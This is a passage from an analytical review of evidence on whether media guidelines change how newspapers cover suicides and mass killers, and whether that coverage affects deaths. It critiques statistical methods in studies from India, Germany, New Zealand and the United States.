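Language is one likely reason. The press council sent out its advice in English, and a national project that monitored suicide coverage focused on English-language media, although only 18% of people in Tamil Nadu can read English. Another reason is that The Hindu had a long relationship with SNEHA, a local suicide-prevention charity. The paper had run free advertisements for helpline volunteers, SNEHA had invited the chairman of the paper's company to an event on media reporting, and the paper decided to write its own policy on suicide stories. In 2018, before the press council acted, its journalists told researchers they were already considering changes. The guidelines may have helped, but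 The Hindu might well have improved without them.

The Hindu also published far fewer suicide stories, down from 0.56 a day to 0.23. Its 2023 figures therefore rest on just 14 articles, so the exact percentages mean little. The decline also shows a flaw in measuring adherence by the share of articles. When a careful newspaper leaves out a story, that story is missing from the sample, and newspapers that print more suicide stories count for more. A newspaper that followed Vienna's example and reported no suicides would not affect the adherence figure.

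### Training and law in Guyana

In 2014 the WHO ranked Guyana's suicide rate the highest in the world. Kaieteur News (2021) reported that the country's media adopted guidelines in September 2021 after a consultation. The newspaper credited responsible reporting with helping to bring the suicide rate down since 2014, but gave no evidence.

Shaw, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of media interventions on the quality and quantity of suicide media*, assessed 545 articles published in Guyana from 2013 to 2023. Over that period, newspapers published fewer stories about suicide, used less stigmatising language and mentioned methods less often. They gave contact details for support services more often, but still rarely followed the advice on protective content.

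Shaw and colleagues attribute the better quality to continued contact with the media rather than to the strength of any single intervention. The drop in the number of stories, by contrast, coincided with a prominent training programme and a law restricting reports of suicides, which the researchers believe is the only such law now in force. A legal restriction is very different from voluntary advice, so the results from Guyana don't show what a guideline alone would have achieved.

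The meta-analysis includes data only from the year before the 2021 guidelines and the year after. If earlier training had already improved coverage, this comparison would fairly estimate what the guidelines added but miss much of the improvement from the whole effort, including the training.

### How much coverage still breaks the advice

Even after coverage improves by a third or a half, most of it can still breach the guidelines. In 2023, after India's guidelines came out, 86.5% of the Tamil Nadu articles still reported the suicide method and only 8.8% gave contact details for a support service. *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers* (Chun, Kim and Lee, 2018) covers five leading South Korean newspapers from 2014 to 2017, a decade after the country's first guidelines, and concludes that journalists were not following the advice well.

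Britain has long had charity guidelines and a press code on suicide. *Online media reporting of suicides* (Utterson, Daoud and Dutta, 2017) checked 229 British online articles from 28 days in November 2014 against nine recommendations from Samaritans and found that 199 (87%) broke at least one. The most common failure was not mentioning a source of support (69.4%), followed by excessive detail about the method (31.0%) and speculation about what triggered the suicide (30.1%).

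The 87% figure makes the coverage sound worse than it was, because an article counts as a breach even if its only fault is lacking a helpline number. On average, an article broke about two of the nine recommendations, and almost none misused statistics or mentioned websites that promote suicide. The figure for methods is more worrying, because the press code also prohibited excessive detail. However, Samaritans may define excessive detail more strictly than the regulator does, and the researchers did not check one another's judgements.

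### Other explanations for the improvement

None of the fourteen studies of coverage has a control group, unlike the study of German newsrooms in 2019. Suicide prevention also became a more prominent public issue in many countries during the years they cover. India, for example, gained new national helplines and its first national prevention strategy. Journalists may have begun to mention helplines because more of them existed.

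*Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* looked at 150 articles from Canada and 150 from Israel, published before and during efforts to engage the media in each country. Adherence improved in both countries on most measures, but because both ran campaigns, comparing them can't show whether the campaigns or a wider trend caused the improvement. Over the whole period, 65.3% of the Israeli articles mentioned the means of suicide, compared with 25.3% of the Canadian ones. The Israeli articles came from tabloids and the Canadian ones from broadsheets, so this gap may have more to do with the type of newspaper than with the country.

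In the meta-analysis, improvements in educating the public and in leaving out the location appeared stronger in studies that began measuring as soon as the guideline came out than in those that began later. This may be because the effects fade when nobody keeps reminding journalists, or because the countries where researchers measured early had better campaigns.

Independence is also a problem, because six of the fifteen studies, including all three on suicides, share at least one author with the meta-analysis. Sinyor's group evaluated the Canadian guideline update on which Sinyor had been lead author. People who know a campaign well can explain why it succeeded or failed, but they have a stake in the answer. That stake could influence the coding, which requires judgments such as whether an article "oversimplifies" a death. Standard scales exist for this coding, but none of the fifteen studies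 used one.

### Suicides

The three studies of suicides cover Austria, Ontario and greater Toronto. The Austrian data are national figures from the years around Vienna's 1987 guidelines. Together, the studies show 3% fewer suicides after a guideline (ratio 0.97, interval 0.84 to 1.11), but the data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The results vary so much between studies (I² = 98.6%) that their average is a poor guide to what happened in any one place.

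The pooled figure is also cruder than the studies behind it. The original analyses allowed for existing trends, but the meta-analysis compares average yearly rates before and after each guideline. For Austria, it compares 17 years with 18, which is long enough for many other influences on suicide to change. The two Canadian studies also aren't independent. Suicides in the Toronto area from 2010 to 2015 come after the guidelines in the Ontario study and before the campaign in the Toronto study, so the meta-analysis counts the same deaths in both the "before" and "after" rates.

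In Toronto, the estimated fall in suicides depended on the method of analysis. Suicides averaged 62.2 a month in the period after the campaign, down from 70.1 before that period. When Sinyor and colleagues adjusted for the economy and population in a time-series analysis, they estimated a fall of 5.4 a month, with an interval from roughly 12 fewer to 1 more. The later period included the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

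A 3% effect would still be worthwhile, since it would mean about 25 fewer deaths a year in the Toronto area. But the Toronto study could reliably detect only a fall of about 10% or more, so its failure to find a significant effect is not good evidence that there was none. Detecting such a small effect would require far more data, or many regions that adopt guidelines at different times.

Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm. The suicide figures can't establish this because they don't rule out an increase, so the argument depends mainly on the evidence that detailed reports encourage imitation. It is a good argument for guidelines that discourage such reports, but it does not extend to every document journalists might follow, as the rise in detailed descriptions of methods after the first edition of Mindset suggests.

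## Training German newsrooms in 2019

Unlike the pooled studies of coverage, the 2019 German study had a control group. Arendt and colleagues offered newsrooms training in suicide reporting. Harmful stories then fell sharply across the German press, but the 22 newsrooms that took the training did not improve significantly more than the 41 that declined it.

### The training and the articles

The researchers made a short video in which an expert explains the guidelines, showed it to professional journalists, and revised it in response to their suggestions. They then chose 63 newsrooms whose full coverage they could search in digital archives and contacted them by email, letter and telephone. They asked journalists to take the training online and gave them a printable summary to share with colleagues.

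Eleven newsrooms, all at local newspapers, took part between 9 April and 22 May 2019. Thirteen took part between 7 October and 3 December, including two from the spring.

Coders then read 4,015 articles about suicide from December 2018 to March 2020. They counted a story as harmful if it gave the method or the location, and 51% did. Together, the 63 newsrooms published an average of 4.2 harmful stories a day, with a high of 63 stories in one day.

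### Harmful stories in trained and untrained newsrooms

Arendt and colleagues used an interrupted time series with a break at the end of each of the two training periods. When the first period ended in spring, the number of harmful stories across the whole press dropped to 0.513 times the expected level. When the second ended in December, it dropped to 0.503 times the expected level. The reported standard errors give 95% intervals of about 0.33 to 0.79 for the first drop and 0.31 to 0.83 for the second, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either.

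The published coefficients imply that, despite two halvings, the number of harmful stories was about the same at the end of March 2020 as in December 2018, or higher. The number had been increasing by 0.5% a day before the spring break, enough to more than double in under six months, and the fitted line kept rising after each drop. The busiest day, when newspapers were covering a sensational case involving several deaths, also came before the spring break. A spike like that late in the baseline would tilt the fitted line upwards and make the next drop look larger.

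For each day, the researchers subtracted the number of harmful stories in the trained newsrooms from the number in the untrained newsrooms, adjusting for how many articles on suicide each group had published. If the training worked, this gap should have widened after each break. It did not change significantly after either one (p = .862 in spring and .270 in December), and both estimated changes were slight decreases. Arendt and colleagues call this "an unexpected finding".

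The small number of trained newsrooms also suggests that the training did not cause the spring drop. Only 11 of the 63 newsrooms, or 17%, had taken part by then. If every newsroom published the same number of harmful stories and those 11 stopped completely, the total would fall by 17%, but the estimated drop was 49%. The 11 local papers could account for that drop only if they had published about half of the country's harmful stories and then stopped.

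A more likely explanation is that newspapers had fewer prominent suicides to cover. The press-wide analysis counts harmful stories without adjusting for the total number of stories about suicide. When a sensational case drops out of the news, the count falls even if journalists write as they did before.

The researchers had also invited the untrained newsrooms to take part. Some editors may have declined the training but taken more care after the invitation, in which case the comparison underestimates the project's effect. But to explain the result, the invitation alone would have had to work about as well as the training. The newsrooms also chose whether to take part, which would normally bias the comparison in favour of the training.

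Without the 41 other newsrooms for comparison, the training would twice have appeared to halve harmful coverage. Some of the improvements in the pooled before-and-after studies could be misleading in the same way. However, those studies mostly measure the share of stories that follow a recommendation, which does not automatically change when newspapers cover fewer suicides.

Stories about people who had come through a crisis did not increase either. Coders found only 137 in sixteen months, 3.4% of all the articles, so the study could have detected only a large change. Arendt and colleagues suggest that it is easier for journalists to leave out a detail than to find and report a hopeful story. According to *Intervention*, the final report abstract published by the project's funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), trained journalists included information on sources of help significantly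 more often. The abstract gives no figures, but the result is consistent with increases in several other countries.

### Days with many harmful stories

In the charts for the two groups, the researchers noticed that the trained newsrooms seemed to have fewer days with unusually many harmful stories. They identified these spikes with software, so that their own expectations would not influence the choice, and found 32.

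| Newsrooms | Spikes before 23 May 2019 (173 days) | Spikes from 23 May 2019 (314 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 untrained | 9 | 15 |
| 22 trained | 4 | 4 |

Arendt and colleagues conclude from an exact McNemar test (p = .019) that the training reduced spikes. Their "dampening-the-spikes hypothesis" would matter if it were true, because celebrity suicides, where the evidence of harm is strongest, produce such spikes. But McNemar's test is the wrong test for these data.

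The test is for paired data, in which researchers measure the same person or thing twice. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children checked for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the problem and one lost it. The other 13 stayed the same, so they give no information about the direction of change. If the transplant made no difference, each child who changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is .070.

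The spikes have no such pairs. Each spike happened once, in one group of newsrooms, either before or after the break. Put into the test, the table yields two numbers that have nothing to do with each other: the 4 spikes in trained newsrooms before the break and the 15 in untrained newsrooms after it. The published p-value matches the probability of a split at least that uneven in 19 coin tosses:

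2 × (1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876) / 2^19 = 10,072 / 524,288 = .019

There is no reason to expect an even split of spikes between trained newsrooms before the break and untrained newsrooms after it. The untrained group had almost twice as many newsrooms (41 compared with 22), and the period after the break was almost twice as long (314 days compared with 173). If spikes were proportional to the number of newsrooms times the number of days, there would be about 3.4 in untrained newsrooms after the break for each one in trained newsrooms before it (41 × 314 / (22 × 173)). The actual ratio was 15 to 4, or 3.75.

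The result also depends on the order of the table's columns. If the later period comes first, the test compares 9 spikes with 4 and gives p = .27 for the same data.

Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for unpaired counts, tests whether the trained newsrooms' share of spikes changed by more than chance would explain. Their share fell from 4 of 13 (31%) to 4 of 19 (21%), which gives a p-value of about .68. Differences at least this unusual would be common if the training had no effect. Spikes in the untrained newsrooms rose from 9 to 15, and the same proportional rise would have taken the trained newsrooms from 4 to between 6 and 7, so the whole finding depends on their having two or three fewer spikes than that. Half of the trained newsrooms were not trained until the autumn, but the table counts everything from 23 May as "after".

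The training may still reduce spikes, but this study provides little evidence that it does. Arendt and colleagues point out that when a state finance minister died at the end of March 2020, the untrained group had a spike and the trained group did not. That is one event, and the researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing the data. A better test would record whether each newsroom had a spike in its coverage before the training and whether it had one afterwards. McNemar's test would be appropriate for those paired data.

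### The estimates of lives saved

The researchers also obtained monthly suicide figures for all sixteen German states from December 2013 to March 2020. Local newsrooms took the training in five states but not in the other eleven. The researchers counted April 2019 as the start of the period after the training, although half of the newsrooms first took part in October or later. Three of the trained newsrooms were national newspapers, which people in both groups of states could read.

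For each group of states, the researchers estimated an immediate change in monthly suicides and a further change that built up month by month.

| States | Immediate change (95% interval) | Further change each month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven without trained local newsrooms | −23.19 (−60.03 to 13.64) | +4.83 (0.003 to 9.66) |
| Five with trained local newsrooms | −10.40 (−32.58 to 11.78) | +2.33 (−0.58 to 5.25) |

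They added the immediate change to twelve times the monthly change. This gave 34.8 extra suicides in the eleven states and 17.6 in the five. They interpreted the difference of about 17 as the number of lives the training saved in a year.

This sum gives the difference for the twelfth month alone, not a total for the year. The researchers followed a guide by Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, which works through a change to Australian prescription rules. Prescriptions dispensed for one drug fell immediately by 3,285 a month, and then by a further 1,397 each month, so there were 4,682 fewer than expected in the first month and 6,079 fewer in the second. The twelfth month in the German calculation was March 2020, when Germany began its first COVID-19 lockdown.

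The yearly total is twelve times the immediate change plus 78 times the monthly change, because 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78. That comes to about 98 extra suicides in the eleven states and 57 in the five, a difference of about 42. The corrected estimate is larger but still very uncertain. The monthly increases differ by 2.5, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 8, so suicides may even have risen faster in the states with trained newsrooms.

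The increase was barely significant in the eleven states (p = .0499) and not significant in the five (p = .116), but this does not show that the two groups of states differed. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes this error. If suicides rose equally in both groups and each analysis had a 50% chance of detecting the rise, only one of the two would find a significant rise half of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* also gives 50% as the highest false-positive rate for two groups.

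Arendt and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the difference between the two groups of states directly. The eleven states had about 30 more suicides a month than the five before April 2019 and about 62 more afterwards. This increase of 32.13 a month is highly significant (interval 13.09 to 51.18, p < .001), but it is hard to believe that the training caused it. The increase amounts to 386 suicides a year, more than twenty times the headline estimate. DFG puts suicides in Germany at over 9,200 a year, with roughly 4,400 of them in the five states. To explain the increase, a short video and a summary sheet would have had to prevent around 8% of suicides in those states.

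The two analyses may disagree because the test of the gap compares average levels before and after April 2019, while the analysis of each group of states allows for seasonal patterns and a gradual change. Any other reason for suicides to rise in the eleven states or fall in the five would also widen the gap. The pandemic could be one such reason, but only for the end of the period. The coverage results make the training an unlikely explanation, because if trained newsrooms did not improve more than untrained ones, their readers had no obvious way to benefit more.

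The researchers call the result "tentative" and say they cannot claim causality. Other factors might explain both the change in coverage and the difference in suicides, they note, and there was no clear starting date because newsrooms were recruited gradually. They also studied only the press, not television or social media. Yet they conclude that their findings support the claim that "high-quality news can save lives", and suggest that similar campaigns might save hundreds of lives a year worldwide. The abstract on DFG's site makes a stronger claim, describing a "slight but significant reduction in the suicide rate". The published paper reports no significant reduction in either group of states, only a smaller estimated increase in the five with trained newsrooms.

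### The experiment with journalism students

There is better evidence that this kind of material can change what people write. *Supporting Reporting* (Scherr, Arendt and Schäfer, 2017) describes a randomised experiment with 78 German journalism students, most of whom had already worked as journalists. Twenty-six watched a four-minute video about the guidelines, 23 read the same advice as text, and 29 saw neither. All then received thirteen blocks of facts about an invented suicide and wrote a headline and a story of up to 250 words.

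| Share of stories that | No material | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentioned the method | 76% | 35% | 38% |
| mentioned the location | 97% | 74% | 73% |
| described a suicide "hotspot" or "epidemic" | 52% | 17% | 12% |
| romanticised the death | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| said where to find help | 14% | 26% | 27% |
| described someone who had coped with a crisis | 41% | 39% | 62% |

The four harmful features became significantly less common, but the changes in the two helpful ones could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the material at random, so a general trend in journalism or a quiet month for news cannot explain the difference. About 69% of the students had already heard of the Werther effect, yet nearly everyone who saw no material gave the location. A reminder just before writing may therefore matter more than general knowledge of the subject.

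Scherr and colleagues conclude that the video had the strongest effects, which is partly why the 2019 project used a video. Their main measure was the number of words in sentences with harmful or helpful content. On this measure, the video group differed significantly from the students who saw nothing (p = .001), but the text group did not (p = .42). Their conclusion again relies on comparing a significant result with a non-significant one, without testing the video against the text. On the harmful features in the table, the text did almost as well as the video.

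The experiment has other weaknesses. Of the 495 people who opened the survey, 417 did not finish it, and most left on the first page, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to follow advice. Arendt coded all the stories, and Scherr, the expert in the video, coded half of them again as a check. The students wrote within minutes of seeing the material and had no editor or deadline.

These conditions help explain why similar material had no clear effect in newsrooms. Every student in the video group had just watched the video, whereas a newspaper could count as trained even if many of its reporters had not seen it. The students also had a quotation about someone who had overcome a crisis, while a working reporter would need to find one. And reporters may forget the advice before their next story about a suicide. Arendt and colleagues describe an earlier American study in which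 sensational headlines and speculation about causes became less common but later returned to their original level.

A randomised trial in newsrooms could show whether the effect holds under these conditions. The 2019 project was close to being one, since it trained newsrooms in two periods about five months apart. If the researchers had first recruited all the willing newsrooms and then randomly chosen which to train in the spring, those waiting until autumn would have been a fair control group for the months in between.

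## Withholding the names and messages of terrorists and mass killers

Since 2012, campaigners in the United States have asked journalists to stop publicising the names and faces of mass killers. They cite suicide reporting as proof that newsrooms can change their habits, and they also worry about imitation, as in the Werther effect. But their main argument is that many mass killers want fame and news coverage gives them that fame. American journalists seem to name killers less often than they once did. Some economists have found that heavy coverage leads to more attacks, though other researchers dispute this. None of this evidence links guidelines, or the omission of names, to fewer attacks.

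### No Notoriety and Don't Name Them

Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son Alex and eleven other people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. The campaign asks journalists to limit their use of a killer's name and picture, and not to publish self-serving statements, videos or manifestos. No Notoriety's *Q & A with Our Founders* makes an exception for killers still at large, if the name and picture could help the police catch them. A similar campaign, Don't Name Them, comes from a police training centre at Texas State University, a school safety foundation and the FBI. In late 2018 a federal commission on school safety also asked the media not to report killers' names and photographs. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019), this was a rare point on which gun-rights and gun-control activists agreed.

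Some French news organisations made similar decisions in 2016, after a series of jihadist attacks. Le Monde stopped publishing photographs of the killers, and the radio station Europe 1 stopped naming them. In 2017, UNESCO published a handbook for journalists on covering terrorism.

In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (2018), the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis set out the academic case for the American campaigns. They point out that many mass shooters have said they want fame, and some have contacted news organisations to get it. Those who seek fame shoot more people than other attackers, often compete to have the most victims, and can inspire others. If the media denied them personal fame, some might not attack.

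Lankford and Madfis want the media to stop publishing killers' names and faces but to keep reporting everything else. In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, Lankford said this includes behaviour that could help people recognise warning signs. A reporter could write "the 2016 Orlando shooter" instead of the killer's name without losing anything of substance. No Notoriety also wants journalists to leave out the killer's own statements.

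Fame-seeking mass shooters get more coverage than others. PsyPost's *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* (2019) reports that about 96% of them were mentioned at least once in the New York Times, compared with about 74% of other mass shooters. The difference may exist only because fame-seekers kill more people, which would attract coverage whatever their motive. But a would-be killer might not care about the reason. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* argues that such a person can learn from the media that a shooting almost guarantees fame, and that more victims bring more fame.

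### How often American journalists name killers

Dahmen and colleagues surveyed 1,318 American newspaper journalists. Most supported covering the perpetrators of mass shootings, and age was generally the best predictor of their views. The journalists were ambivalent about whether coverage encourages copycats. IJNet's *Study seeks 1,300 journalists' opinions on improving coverage of mass shootings* makes the stronger claim that most did not acknowledge a copycat effect. It also cites the media scholar Zeynep Tufekci, who thinks the harm comes from repeatedly showing a killer's name and face, not from naming him once. If Tufekci is right, counting the articles that contain a name is a poor measure, because an article that names the killer once counts the same as one that names him fifty times.

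Poynter, a journalism institute, reports that stories now often leave out the killer's name, and that those that include it usually do so about a third of the way down and rarely in the headline. But few outlets have publicly promised to follow all of No Notoriety's advice, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics in *When coverage is what they want*. Editors may have accepted the campaign's argument without adopting its rules, or reached the same view on their own.

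The available counts show that news outlets still name killers. *A comparative content analysis of newspaper coverage about extreme risk protection order policies* found that over a quarter of articles named someone who had committed gun violence. These policies let courts temporarily remove guns from people judged dangerous. Media Matters' *Mass shootings in the United States* counted 108 mentions of the Buffalo and Uvalde killers' names on Fox News, 47 on CNN and 24 on MSNBC. These totals don't account for how long each channel spent on the story. Neither count has a baseline from before the campaigns, so they can't show how much naming has declined.

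### The Christchurch trial agreement

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist shot dead 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He streamed the attack live on Facebook and left a manifesto, so publicity was part of his plan. Four days later the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, vowed never to say his name.

On 1 May 2019, five news organisations (TVNZ, Stuff, Mediaworks, NZME and RNZ) announced how they would cover Brenton Tarrant's trial. The NZ Media Freedom Committee's *Reporting the Trial of Brenton Tarrant* (2019) committed them to limiting coverage of statements championing white supremacist or terrorist ideology, including the manifesto, as far as open justice allowed. They would not report any message, symbol or hand signal with which the accused or his associates promoted white supremacy, and would pixelate any they could not keep out of a picture. They would also send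 experienced journalists where possible. The agreement sets no penalty for breaking these terms and does not forbid naming Tarrant.

The trial never took place because the killer pleaded guilty in March 2020, leaving only a sentencing hearing that August. RNZ's *Christchurch mosque shooter's sentencing* (2020) reported that the judge banned live reporting of the hearing. Journalists, including those from overseas, could publish only in set windows. Coverage centred on the survivors and bereaved families, according to RNZ's *Media spotlight survivors and victims as gunman faces justice* (2020). Because the court controlled what journalists could publish and when, it is impossible to tell how much the agreement itself changed the coverage.

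Ellis (2023), in *Media, the courts, and terrorism*, concedes that a long trial might have exposed problems. Ellis is a former editor-in-chief of the New Zealand Herald and once chaired the committee behind the agreement, so is not a detached observer. Ellis credits years of regular contact between judges, officials and editors, and argues that editors accept solutions more readily when they have been consulted. Experience with suicide guidelines in Canada and Australia supports this argument.

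### Coverage of the attack in New Zealand and abroad

The best figures on how New Zealand covered the killer come mostly from the weeks before the agreement. Researchers at the University of Otago (2020) examined 749 reports about the shootings that major newspapers published between 15 March and 15 June 2019. Only 53 (7.1%) named the killer, and his name appeared in two headlines. By comparison, 85% of print articles named the killers in the six months after the mass shootings in Norway in 2011 and Las Vegas in 2017.

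The Otago researchers think Ardern's appeal probably influenced editors. Newsrooms also made their own decisions. RNZ's *Research looks at media's 'unprecedented' response to the March 15 attacks* (2020) reports that The Spinoff refused to name the killer, while RNZ, the Herald, TVNZ and Stuff chose to name him sparingly. The law also influenced coverage, because New Zealand's censor ruled the manifesto objectionable, which made publishing it illegal.

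Another explanation is that New Zealand's journalists felt close to the victims. Ellis and Muller compared almost 300 newspaper stories from New Zealand and Australia. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Mosque attacks*, 34% of the New Zealand stories in the first three days focused on the victims, compared with 8% of the Australian stories. Ellis and Muller argue in *The proximity filter* (2020) that distance made Australian editors more willing to publish disturbing material. Some published shot-by-shot descriptions, which New Zealanders could read online.

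Melbourne Asia Review's *'Curly-Haired Kid to Killer'* disagrees, saying that Australian newspapers gave victims considerable attention. But only nine of the 77 articles it examined from three Australian papers told victims' stories, or 12%, which is close to the 8% cited above. More articles covered the killer's childhood, family and troubles.

*What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting*, published in CJR by Baumgartner, Bermejo and colleagues, is a larger comparison. It checked 6,337 stories from 508 national news sources in five English-speaking countries against seven rules drawn from No Notoriety and similar campaigns, including rules against naming the killer, his manifesto or the online forum he used. The killer's name appeared in 14% of the American coverage and 30% of the British. The Daily Mail broke all seven rules and let readers download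 the manifesto until critics objected.

Readers were more likely to see the name than these percentages suggest. Under 20% of all the stories named the killer, but 47% of those with more than 50,000 Facebook shares did. A BBC story that named both him and his manifesto had almost 700,000 shares. These figures don't prove that naming a killer attracts readers, since large outlets reach more people whatever they print, and the week's most popular story, with almost 1.4 million shares, was the New Zealand Herald's biographies of the victims.

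### Effects on readers' beliefs

Susanna Every-Palmer, who led the Otago research, believes that not naming the killer made New Zealanders more likely to support policy changes. If a story is about one bad man, locking him up seems to solve the problem. New Zealand's newspapers instead wrote about how easily the killer had bought his guns. Parliament restricted semi-automatic weapons in April 2019 with almost no opposition.

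The research doesn't show that leaving out the attacker's name affected public opinion, because it analysed news reports, not the views of people who had read different kinds of coverage. The government announced its ban within a week of the attack, before most of the coverage in the sample appeared. Support for gun control has also risen after American shootings in which the media named the killer, though it soon fell again.

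The words journalists choose for an attacker can affect beliefs about a whole group. Santa Clara University's *An Ethics Report Card* cites a comparison of coverage of the Orlando nightclub massacre, committed by a Muslim, and the Las Vegas shooting, committed by a non-Muslim. About 55% of articles on Orlando called the killer a "gunman", compared with more than 80% of those on Las Vegas. Only 5% of the Las Vegas articles called the killer a "terrorist". The two men differed in motive as well as religion, so prejudice may not explain the whole gap.

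Christian von Sikorski and colleagues have tested a different remedy by comparing news reports on Islamist terrorism that did or did not distinguish terrorists from Muslims in general. Their experiments suggest that reports without the distinction can make readers more hostile to Muslims. Adding the distinction takes a sentence and withholds nothing from readers. But like other experiments on readers, these can't show what would happen if newspapers adopted the practice.

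### Coverage and later terrorist attacks

It is hard to tell whether coverage causes attacks because other things affect both. If a terrorist leader threatens more violence, newspapers will cover the threat and attacks may follow, even if the coverage has no effect. The police may also tighten security after a heavily reported attack, which would hide any increase in attacks that the coverage would otherwise have caused.

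The economist Michael Jetter got around this problem in *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (2017) by using one-day natural disasters in the United States that reduced news coverage of terrorism. A storm in Tennessee takes up space in the New York Times but has no other obvious connection with terrorism in Iraq. If fewer attacks follow in Iraq when an attack there coincides with the storm, the missing coverage is a plausible reason. Economists call the storm an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause.

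Jetter's data have 61,132 entries, one for each day that a country outside the United States suffered an attack between 1970 and 2012. For each entry, Jetter counted the New York Times articles that mentioned the country and subtracted the country's daily average.

| | No US disaster that day | US disaster that day |
|---|---|---|
| Articles above the country's average | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Attacks in the country over the next week | 5.04 | 3.84 |

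A disaster was therefore associated with 0.66 fewer articles and 1.20 fewer attacks, a ratio of 1.8 attacks per article. After adjusting for the country, the type of attack, recent violence and the time of year, Jetter estimated the effect of one article at 1.4 more attacks, or about three deaths. An ordinary regression with the same adjustments found no significant link, so the conclusion depends entirely on using disasters to estimate the effect.

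Jetter checked whether terrorists had merely postponed their attacks, but attacks did not rebound in the following 60 days. The database of attacks relies heavily on news reports, so it might have missed some attacks during a disaster, but Jetter found no sign of this. Coverage also did not "predict" attacks in the week before it, which it could not have caused.

The figure of 1.4 attacks per article includes the effect of other lost coverage, because a disaster also pushes foreign news off American television and out of other newspapers. Its margin of error may also be too small. The disasters affect only 2.5% of the observations, and countries attacked on the same day share the same disaster. Jetter allowed for links between attacks within a country, but not between countries on the same day.

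### Coverage and later mass shootings

Jetter and Jay Walker then applied the method to the United States in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018). They measured how much of ABC's evening news between January 2013 and June 2016 had "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline. As competing news, they used deaths worldwide from extreme temperatures and wildfires. They estimated that an average level of coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, more than half of those that occurred.

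A few disasters dominate this analysis. Based on the average and maximum in the paper, a single day accounts for almost a fifth of all the disaster deaths, although Jetter and Walker report similar results after allowing for extreme values. They also counted every incident in which a gunman shot at least four people, including gang and family violence, which has little to do with the fame-seeking killers the campaigns focus on.

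The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), covers 2006 to 2017 and uses a different set of disasters, consisting of 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic events in countries where at least 50,000 American emigrants live. An increase of one standard deviation (0.389) in shooting news raised the number of mass shootings by 73% of a standard deviation. The effect faded after three to four weeks, whereas in the earlier version it disappeared after twelve days.

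The new estimate is too large to take literally. The 274 shootings took place on 265 of 4,383 days, nine of which had two, so the daily standard deviation was about 0.25. If shooting news is measured in segments per day, the estimate implies that each segment caused about 0.47 shootings (0.73 × 0.25 / 0.389), and that ABC's 490 segments caused about 230 of the 274. If the outcome is shootings over a week, as in the earlier version, the segments would have caused roughly 600, more than twice as many as took place. Coverage may well encourage some shootings, but it can't plausibly explain nearly all of them.

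Other researchers have looked for contagion in the timing of the shootings themselves. Editor & Publisher's *Do Journalists Deserve Some Blame for America's Mass Shootings* describes a 2015 study by Towers and colleagues that found one mass shooting makes another more likely for 13 days. But shootings can also cluster for other reasons, such as the time of year. Jetter and Walker's earlier data show more than one shooting a day in June, July and August but fewer than one every two days in January.

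*The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox and colleagues, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper models the timing of mass public shootings since 2000 together with news coverage, so that each can affect the other. Shootings greatly increased coverage, but coverage had little short-term effect on later shootings. The researchers also found no strong tendency for one shooting to set off another. They did not study imitation over longer periods, such as when killers copy the 1999 Columbine school shooting years later.

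Individual cases don't establish whether media attention makes the next mass shooting come sooner. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* reports that an index of media attention rose by 14% after the Las Vegas shooting and by 241% after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The next mass shooting came 17 days after Las Vegas and 23 days after Parkland. Both gaps were somewhat shorter than average but not unusual.

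The disagreement is partly about method. If police and families become more watchful after a heavily covered shooting, an analysis of timing could miss a real effect. Using disasters is meant to avoid that problem. But Fox and colleagues studied the type of shooting that the campaigns hope to prevent, and their result doesn't imply that news coverage caused most of the country's mass shootings. Evidence that coverage encourages terrorism is stronger than evidence that it encourages mass shootings.

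### Whether a missing name would make a difference

Even if Jetter and Walker are right, their findings support reducing coverage rather than omitting names. Lankford and Madfis want journalists to report everything except the perpetrator's name and face, which would leave the amount of coverage about the same. Rowen, in *Does Naming the Shooter in the Media Lead to More Mass Violence*, also finds it unclear whether removing the name would help.

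Jetter and Walker also doubt that fame is the main motive. Shootings were no less common during the Super Bowl, the Olympics and the Academy Awards, when a killer could expect less attention. They were more common on or after the anniversaries of infamous shootings, which suggests imitation. If killers copy earlier shootings and don't care about fame, a detailed report that leaves out the killer's name could do as much harm as one that includes it.

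The test of fame is weak, however, because those three events took up only about 125 days of the twelve years. One would expect about eight shootings in that time, so even a substantial drop could go unnoticed. Terrorists may behave differently. Jetter found that attacks worldwide fell from 7.9 a day to 6.4 during football World Cups, which might mean that terrorists avoid days when other events fill the news.

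A direct test would compare the number of mass shootings before and after newsrooms stopped naming killers, but mass shootings are too rare for this to detect a modest benefit. There were 274 in twelve years, so a 10% reduction would prevent about two a year. A simple comparison would need roughly 65 years of data on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. It would need only about two years on each side to detect a halving, but it still could not rule out other causes.

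### The public interest in naming killers

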